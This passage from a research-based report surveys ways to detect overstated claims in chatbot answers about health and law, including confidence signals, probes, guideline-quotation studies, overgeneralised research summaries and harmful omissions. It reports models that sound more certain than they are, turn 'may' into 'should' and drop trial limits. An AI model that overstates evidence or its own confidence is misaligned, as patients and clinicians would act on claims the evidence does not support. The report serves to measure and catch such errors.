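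$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2},$$

where $x$ stands for the predicted scores and $y$ for the reference scores, $\rho$ is their ordinary correlation, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are standard deviations and means. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when a scorer ranks claims correctly but is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

| Scorer | CCC | Average error |
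|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5-mini (high reasoning effort), untrained | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 |

After training, a small model scored better than every untrained model in the comparison, but an average error of 0.153 is still larger than the difference between the two mildest of the four wordings. The reference scores are averages of the eight models' ratings, so the table shows how closely a scorer matches that panel, and only the 30 sets connect the panel's ratings to human judgement.

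Much of this may not carry over to AI answers about health or law. A scientific paper contains the evidence for its own claims, but a chatbot's answer often cites little or nothing, so someone has to find the evidence first. Answers also lack peer reviews. The scorer was trained on experiments and proofs in one field, so its training data included no trials that excluded pregnant women or rulings that bind only one state's courts. James and colleagues expect that other fields may require adaptation, and they advise treating a high score as a reason for closer human review, not rejection. The method of collecting graded labels looks easier to transfer than the trained scorer, but a version for health or law would need ratings from clinicians or lawyers.

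### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Ordinary fact-checking systems have been through the kind of transfer test that RIGOURATE still lacks. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran the same systems on four collections of claims. SciFact contains biomedical claims written by experts. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims to check against web pages, and ClimateFEVER contains climate claims to check against Wikipedia. ClimateCheck contains social-media posts about the climate to check against a library of about 394,000 scientific abstracts.

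Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest, was the best system on SciFact, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) of 70.0%. On ClimateCheck it scored 31.5%, slightly below the 32.8% from random guessing. A simple classifier that saw only the words of each ClimateCheck claim, and no evidence, scored 59.5%.

That last figure partly reflects a flaw in the benchmark, because the wording of its claims evidently reveals many of the labels. A comparison within one model is more informative. Adding retrieved evidence to the claim raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24.4 points on ClimateCheck. Much of the problem lies in the search, since the accuracy of the two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points across the four collections when the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with ones that human annotators had chosen.

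Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the contest limited entrants to modest hardware and one minute per claim, so current systems should do better in absolute terms. But a stronger judge may not remove the problem. When Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a frontier proprietary model, it also scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. On AVeriTeC, an agent that searched repeatedly did better than a single search, but its score was still far below the one reached with the right passages.

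In ClimateCheck, informal posts differ from formal abstracts much as a chatbot's plain-language health advice differs from the clinical literature. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that a detector will be as accurate on its own system's claims as it was in published tests. It needs to label a sample of those claims and test the detector on them. The labels should also record whether the search found relevant evidence, because "not enough information" can mean either that the chatbot went beyond the evidence or that the search missed relevant evidence.

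## Signals in the wording and inside the model

Some detectors don't search for evidence. They use only the claim and the model that wrote it, so a missing passage can't mislead them, and most need little enough compute to run on every claim.

| Signal | What goes in | What score comes out | Access needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty words | The text of the claim | How assertive it sounds | The text only | The same word means different things in different settings |
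| Stated confidence | A request for a percentage | The percentage | Permission to question the model | The figure is often far too high |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several answers to one question | How much their meanings vary | Permission to question the model many times | Some errors come out the same every time |
| Token probabilities | One answer | How probable its words were for the model | The probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide | Common errors can be highly probable |
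| Probe | The model's activations | The probability of whatever label it learned | The model's internals and labelled examples | New subjects and formats |

These scores can track accuracy, internal confidence or strength of evidence. If a model says that magnesium helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep faster, accuracy is whether magnesium does this, internal confidence is how firmly the model settles on that answer, and strength of evidence is how well the trials support it. Most research tests the scores against accuracy or internal confidence, but a score can do well on either test and still track strength of evidence poorly.

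### Words of certainty and doubt

A program can count words such as "may" and "definitely", but a trained scorer handles context better. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts, including newspaper comments, scientific writing and AI-written arguments. They trained GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to predict the ratings, and its mean squared error was less than half that of earlier methods. In the gap formula, such a scorer estimates $s$, the strength the wording asserts, but not $e$.

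Assertive wording was a poor guide to how sure the model was. Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain each verdict. They found a correlation of only 0.3 between how assertive the explanations sounded and how certain GPT-4 reported being, after adjusting the reported certainty for calibration.

A detector could learn how often a model is right when it uses a phrase such as "fairly certain", whatever people normally mean by it, but that rate can change from one dataset to another. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* with seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets that covered medicine and law among other subjects. They measured how often answers containing each phrase were right, and used those rates to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error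 was 8 points within a dataset but 18 points on a different one. The ranking of the phrases by accuracy also changed, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between datasets. A detector tuned on trivia could therefore badly misjudge how reliable the same model's "probably" is in an answer about a drug.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test of whether uncertainty phrases match a model's internal confidence. They estimated that confidence by drawing more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the original sentence. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the phrases again tracked confidence better within a dataset than between datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within datasets and 0.26 between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors (0.08 and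 0.12), but its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever phrase it used, which makes a low error easy to achieve.

Most of the models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The presence of a hedge can therefore be more useful to a detector than the choice of hedge.

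How certain a model sounds, and how well that matches its accuracy, can vary greatly with the role it is given. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found this in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* when they put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. A company that changes its chatbot's instructions may therefore need to recalibrate its detector. Readers also interpret expressions of uncertainty differently. In research the paper surveys, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

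### How far people rely on confident wording

People act on confident wording even when it is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) began by measuring how often strongly worded answers were wrong. They gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include an expression of certainty or doubt. Averaged across languages, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, with a range from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The average for Llama 3.1 8B was 49%.

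They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. On average, they relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
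|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| How often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how often someone would accept a wrong answer when the wording is strong. It is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions.

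Adding hedges may not protect readers. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese. A company that tests its warnings only on English speakers could miss this difference.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements with no certainty words, such as "Magnesium helps people fall asleep faster", even more than on strongly worded ones. A detector that searches for "definitely" and "certainly" would miss such statements, so it has to treat a missing hedge as a strong assertion.

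### Stated confidence

Asking a model for a percentage avoids the problem of interpreting words. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Their measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between what the model predicted and what happened:

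$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{(q_1-o_1)^2 + \dots + (q_N-o_N)^2}{N}.$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability the model gave for answer $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and correctly reports a 25% chance of being right each time scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

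Good calibration on such questions may not carry over to harder ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a set of open conjectures in geometric analysis. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking. The model's estimates had an AUROC of 71.4%, although this figure is imprecise because it rests on only nine successes.

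Small models also often fail to give their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small models' stated confidence on hard ten-option questions was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

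One explanation is that a model's stated confidence draws on a different internal signal from the one that tracks its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two signals are directions in the models' activations, almost at right angles to each other. Steering the stated percentage to match the accuracy signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

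None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models are not always better calibrated, so anyone who wants to use these three models' stated confidence should test it first.

### Repeated answers and token probabilities

Instead of asking how sure a model is, a program can ask the original question several times. Suppose a tenant wants to know how much notice a landlord must give. Of ten answers, six say 30 days, three say 60 and one says 90. A common score for such disagreement is semantic entropy, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out step by step. A language model groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. The program then computes

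$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Here $H$ is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Long answers rarely match as a whole, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to one claim at a time. It samples 25 new answers, labels each as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and computes the entropy of those labels. This version should detect overstatement better. For example, if the claim is that magnesium "helps" and half of the new answers say only that it "may help", those answers don't support the claim, and the entropy rises.

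The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation required for every answer and misses any error that the model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one dataset.

Token probabilities need only one answer. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For an answer of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, a program can take the geometric mean of their probabilities,

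$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i)\Big),$$

and treat a low value as a warning. One weakness is that a model may be sure of a fact but have many ways to phrase it, which lowers the probability of each. A variant called P(True) gets round this by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of the token "True". For overstatement there is a further problem. If most articles about magnesium say that it "helps", that word will be probable whatever the trials found.

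Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested all these methods separately on errors that a model repeated in every one of 15 extra samples and on errors that varied. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Token probabilities | 82% | 63% |
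| P(True) | 76% | 63% |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 91% | 73% |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 92% | 79% |

Semantic entropy was the best of the training-free methods when a model's errors varied from answer to answer, but it did no better than chance when the model repeated the same error. This almost follows from the definition, since a repeated error has zero entropy, just as a repeated correct answer does. The other methods also did worse on repeated errors, which is less obvious and more worrying.

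In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which date from 2024, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many that stayed the same. If the trend has continued, repeated sampling now catches a smaller share of errors.

A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues combined the same-dataset probe in the table with one that read a second model's activations, AUROC on repeated errors rose from 79% to 87%.

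### How probes work

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each layer. A probe takes one such list, $\mathbf{h}$, often from the last token of a claim, and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for one kind of labelled example and low for the other, without changing the model. The probe learns to estimate whatever the labels record, which is accuracy if answers are marked right or wrong and the evidence grade if the evidence is graded.

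*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes that used 19 different kinds of input, on five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Simple probes on raw activations were hard to beat on questions like those in their training data, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. The advantage of these probes narrowed on other datasets, particularly when the type of question changed. Performance dropped less for probes that used more compressed inputs, such as the highest token probabilities.

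The researchers also trained probes on short questions and applied them to claims from longer AI-written passages about people, cities, films and other subjects. The best probes needed only one answer and were broadly competitive with methods that sampled five. But results varied between models and subjects, and some probes performed close to chance.

A company using a closed model can't read the model's activations, but it could run the finished claims through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. Srey and colleagues found this approach promising.

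### A probe for the strength of clinical evidence

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether a probe can recover the strength of evidence itself, using 20,611 clinical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low. The grades came mainly from three systems: the US Preventive Services Task Force, a similar panel for community health programmes, and a ranking of individual trials in an automatic database called Trialstreamer.

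The 22 open-weight models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and included general, medical and reasoning models. For each one, Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe on about 14,400 claims and tested it on 3,093 others. He also prompted the models to state the grade of each test claim. The probes had a median accuracy of 47%. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades, and the grades stated by the other 16 were right only 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking among four grades at random. Showing the models eight graded examples didn't improve accuracy.

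The probes' 47% accuracy is slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have achieved by always answering "low", the grade given to 1,501 of the test claims. Their median AUROC of 71.8%, averaged over the four grades, is better evidence that they learned something, since always giving the same answer would score 50%.

The comparison with the models' stated grades also favors the probes. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, where the grade reflects how a trial's estimated risk of bias compares with that of other trials in the database. The probes could learn this convention from thousands of examples, but the models received at most eight. A sentence reporting a trial's result also seldom indicates how well the researchers ran the trial. The models' stated grades were clearly useless on these claims, but that doesn't show that the models represented the right grades internally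 and failed to report them. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some training might narrow the gap.

The controls show that the probes had largely picked up vocabulary. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word fragments reached an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than the probe for any of the 22 models, and adding a model's activations never improved it. This classifier was also better than the probes at ordering pairs of claims with different grades, even when the claims had similar wording. The probes did detect more than length and hedging, since they beat a classifier based on length, hedges and word frequency by 11 points.

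Vocabulary differs between sources, and the probes transferred poorly. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two grading systems and tested them on the third, the median AUROC was 52.0%, no better than with shuffled labels. On new clinical topics, the median was 58.0%, but results ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims shared one source and pattern of grades, so the probes were in effect identifying the source.

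Another control tested whether the probes were detecting truth rather than the evidence grade. In a set of claims built so that grade and truth were unrelated, the direction that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance. This supports treating evidence and accuracy as separate targets, although the test had few suitable claims outside the low grade.

Tayebi Arasteh trained probes to flag claims with a low or very low grade. Their median AUROC was 69.2%, and a simple text classifier did about as well. A hospital with similar claims could get much the same ranking without access to a model's internals. But a chatbot can easily write a weak claim in the vocabulary of a guideline, and neither method can reliably catch it.

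### Why a good score cannot clear a claim

Suppose two large trials published tomorrow find that magnesium has no effect on sleep. The chatbot's earlier answer would then be badly overstated, but its detector scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the answer's wording, token probabilities and activations. Adding the trials to the model's prompt would help, since its activations would then depend on them, but someone would have to find the trials first. Even then, a probe would only estimate whether the trials support the claim, and a reviewer would still have to check the claim against them.

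These signals are still useful for deciding which claims to check first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are overstated and a detector has an AUROC of 70%. If the scores of overstated and sound claims follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 highest-scoring claims will include about 26 overstated ones, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. If reviewers check only those 100 claims, they will miss the other 74 overstated ones, and the chance that any given unchecked claim is overstated will have fallen only from 10% to about 8%.

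## Health claims

After a detector identifies a health claim, a support judge or a reviewer has to compare it with trials and guidelines. This is simplest as five separate checks, and a claim can easily pass four and fail the fifth. The checks cover which people the claim applies to, what effect it describes, how certain it sounds, whether it states a cause, and what action it recommends.

According to one of the four guidelines in the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, atorvastatin and rosuvastatin "can achieve high-intensity LDL-C reductions" and "are preferred for patients at high/very high ASCVD risk". Both drugs are statins, which lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, and ASCVD is disease from clogged arteries, which causes heart attacks and many strokes. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 quoted the guideline's sentence to support a more detailed claim, that high-intensity statins (40–80 mg of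 atorvastatin or 20–40 mg of rosuvastatin) are preferred for patients at high risk because they can lower LDL by at least 50%.

| Check | Guideline sentence | GLM-5.2's claim | Invented wording that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients at high or very high risk | Patients at high risk | "Anyone with raised cholesterol" |
| Effect | "High-intensity" reductions in LDL | Reductions of at least 50%, at stated doses | "Prevents most heart attacks" |
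| Certainty | "Can achieve" | "Can achieve" | "Will halve your LDL" |
| Cause | The drugs lower LDL | The same | None for LDL, since the guideline already states a cause |
| Recommendation | "Preferred" | "Preferred" | "Every patient at high risk must take one" |

GLM-5.2's claim fails only the check on effect, because the quoted sentence does not include the doses or the 50% figure. Both are correct, since cardiologists define high-intensity treatment as a dose that lowers LDL by at least 50%, and these are the usual doses. The claim does not overstate anything, and a second quotation would provide the missing support.

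Certainty and recommendation need separate checks, even when one sentence contains both. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked about a 50-year-old man with high blood pressure and kidney disease, gave a target below 130/80. It called this a Class I recommendation, the strongest class, with strong evidence for the 130 but only expert opinion for the 80. It cited no source for these ratings. If it described the guideline correctly, "he should aim for below 130/80" is sound, but "trials show that he needs to get below 130/80" is overstated, because only expert opinion supports the 80.

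A trial's findings usually come with more limits than a guideline's recommendations, so a summary can omit more of them. In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee quote a summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B that called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary roughly kept the population but dropped the comparison with a placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. The trial's stated conclusion didn't mention safety, so a reviewer would have to check the side effects in the full paper before deciding whether "safe" was justified.

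Checking whether the source supports a causal claim matters most when the source is an observational study. The reviewer looks for "associated with", "linked to" or similar words in the source, then checks whether similar wording appears in the claim.

### Quotations from four guidelines

Checking is much quicker if the chatbot supplies the right passage. Zhang and colleagues' September 2026 study tested how well fourteen models do this. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the sections most likely to contain each answer, and all fourteen models received the same sections. The instructions called for two or three short sentences, with short quotations.

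The researchers scored the answers with what they call a claim funnel. Each claim, defined as a whole sentence, first needed a citation. The quotation then had to appear in the cited section, apart from small formatting differences or a marked gap. Next, the judge decided whether the quotation supported at least part of the claim, and whether it supported all of it. Finally, if a claim was only partly supported because it added something to the quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections for the missing support. The table shows eight of the models, with each figure given as a percentage of that model's claims.

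| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
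| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The larger models lose almost no claims until the quotation has to support the whole claim. The smaller models fall behind at the first step, which requires a citation, partly because of where they put their citations. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of the answer, but each one counts only for the claim just before it. If each citation counted for the five claims before it, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%.

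The "fully supported" column reflects more than the quality of the evidence. Long sentences need more backing, and more than half of Claude Opus 5's cited claims had 35 words or more. Its quotations fully supported 28% of those and 59% of its claims under 25 words. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so length explains only part of the gap between them. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a quotation that supports every point instead of a short quotation, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Scores also varied under identical instructions, as two further runs gave Claude Opus 5 43.4% and 43.2%.

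The judge was also slightly harsh. Two people labelled 30 claims it had rated fully supported, 30 it had rated partly supported, and 10 it had placed in neither group. They agreed with all 30 "fully supported" verdicts. Whenever either of them disagreed with the judge, they rated the claim as better supported than the judge had, which fits its instructions to choose the less generous verdict when in doubt. They considered four or five of the 30 partly supported claims fully supported. If that rate held for Claude Opus 5, its 37.1% would rise to about 46%, which would not close the gap with GPT-5.4. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

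### Incomplete quotations and overstated claims

Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 645 claims, and the judge's verdicts on them show how different "unsupported" is from "overstated":

| Result for Claude Opus 5 | Claims |
|---|---|
| The quotation fully supports the claim | 244 |
| The claim adds something, and the search found support for it in the sections | 316 |
| The claim adds something, and the search found no support | 31 |
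| The claim overstates what the quotation contains | 54 |

Of the 54 overstated claims, about 8% of the total, 40 overstate strength, 9 overstate scope and 5 present an association as a cause.

A detector that flagged every incomplete quotation would flag 401 of the 645 claims (62%). Only about one in seven of those flags would mark an overstatement. For nearly four in five, the support missing from the quotation is in the guideline sections, and a reviewer who kept finding it there would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

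To find overstatement, the detector should search for the missing passage before it flags anything. For Claude Opus 5, that would leave 85 flags. Almost two thirds (54) would be for overstatements, and the other 31, for additions with no support in the sections, would still be worth checking.

These numbers are uncertain. A program confirmed that each recovered passage was in the guideline, but the people who checked the judge didn't check whether the passages supported the claims. The search also covered only additions, so some of the 54 claims that the judge called inflated might be fine too. For example, the quotation might contain "may consider" while another sentence in the same section contains "should".

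The count of 54 also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5-mini found 37 overstated claims in the same answers, and Grok 4.3 found 27. The human check can't settle which count is right, because it covered only how much support the quotation gave, not the kind of failure. The next table compares three of the models, giving each figure as a percentage of the claims that had a genuine quotation.

| Model that wrote the claims | Not fully supported by the quotation | Overstated, according to DeepSeek V4 Flash | Overstated, according to GPT-5-mini | Overstated, according to Grok 4.3 |
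|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Two of the three judges found that Gemini 3.8 Flash overstated the guidelines more often than Claude Opus 5, and the third found little difference, although Gemini's quotations make it look much more reliable. A hospital that chose between the two based on how complete their quotations were could choose the one that more often turns "may" into "should". All three judges found that GPT-5.4 overstated the guidelines least of the three models. The study did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

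### Summaries of medical research

Overstatement seems to be much more common when a model summarizes research in its own words, although researchers have measured it differently. Peters and Chin-Yee had their ten models summarize 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. A generic statement describes a whole category without a number or limit ("parental warmth is protective"). A present-tense statement presents a result from one sample as generally true. An action-guiding statement turns a finding into advice. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained a broad conclusion and the original contained none.

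They tested the six newest models on the 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. The table shows the percentage of summaries that overgeneralised under three prompts. A blank means they did not test that prompt.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
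| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already drew a broad conclusion, so LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of the 80 that it could have.

Adding the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may somehow have prompted it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of broad conclusions instead fell from 14% to 8%, so anyone who relies on such an instruction needs to test it on their own model. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

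The researchers compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for clinicians. The experts' summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles themselves did, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If a third of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, the models' share would have been about 71%, or roughly twice as high.

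### Testing the objection that summaries should generalise

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this scoring treats ordinary inference as error. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and authors routinely go further in their own discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to tell them what a finding means, so a summary can count as overgeneralised merely for stating what most readers would reasonably infer. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are legitimate, and they did not assess whether the evidence warranted each one. They reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the text contains.

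Their paper includes nine randomly selected pairs of original and summary, seven of them about health. Putting those seven through the five checks gives a small test of the objection:

| Subject and model | Change from the original | Overstated? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery and cancer (DeepSeek) | "Was associated with" became "is associated with" | No |
| Coffee and extra heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) | Past tense became present | No |
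| Genital herpes after a first episode (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Past tense became present | No |
| Blood clots after joint replacement (LLaMA 3.3 70B) | The 90-day limit and the restriction to osteoarthritis disappeared | Slightly, in population and effect |
| Diabetes risk after gestational diabetes (ChatGPT-4o) | "Was associated with" a lower risk became "significantly lowers the risk" | Yes, in cause |
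| Mediterranean diet for heart patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Results "supporting the use" of the diet made it "a preferred dietary approach" | Yes, in recommendation |
| A vein procedure for blocked leg arteries (DeepSeek) | A procedure that was safe and feasible became "safe and effective" | Yes, in effect |

Grawitch is right about three of the seven, where only the tense changed and no reader would act differently. The true share of harmless changes may well be higher, because the nine pairs include three of each kind of broad conclusion, but advice was much rarer than the other kinds in the models for which the paper gives a breakdown. Both health examples of advice are overstated, while of the five examples of the more common kinds, only the one about gestational diabetes clearly is. The published rates therefore probably overstate the problem, though five examples are too few to tell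 by how much.

The objection doesn't explain why some models and people overgeneralise more than others. LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised five times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same abstracts, under the same scoring. The experts at NEJM Journal Watch also had to make findings useful to busy readers, and did so without broadening them significantly.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the text, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He acknowledges that a test on one article is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a hospital should measure the rate of overgeneralisation in the model it uses instead of assuming a rate from 2025. The hospital should count summaries that drop limits on a claim, add causal claims or strengthen advice, and ignore those that change the tense alone.

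### What an answer leaves out

All of these checks start from something in the answer, so they can't detect omissions, which are often the most dangerous flaw in a medical answer.

The best measurements come from the NOHARM benchmark. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and it was updated in July 2026. Its 100 cases come from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, altered to protect the patients. Each case has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly necessary). Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a necessary one is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

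A model then compares each answer with the list. Its agreement with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) was about the same as theirs with one another (0.78). The table gives the percentage of cases in which the advice could have caused severe harm, for 10 of the 24 systems in the July 2026 version:

| System | Kind | Potential for severe harm (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | Tool for clinicians | 2.9 |
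| Doximity Ask | Tool for clinicians | 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence | Tool for clinicians | 5.1 |
| Glass Health | Tool for clinicians | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 9.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General model | 19.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General model | 24.6 |

The tools for clinicians search medical literature before answering. The differences among the four are not statistically significant. Doing nothing had more potential for harm than following advice from any of the language models.

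More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a claim checker would miss even if it caught every bad recommendation. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable. A checker with the right guideline could flag that, since the standard advice after such a reaction is to stop. But it would pass an answer about a bladder infection that recommended the right antibiotic at the right dose and left out which symptoms should send the patient back to a doctor, because every claim in the answer would be correct.

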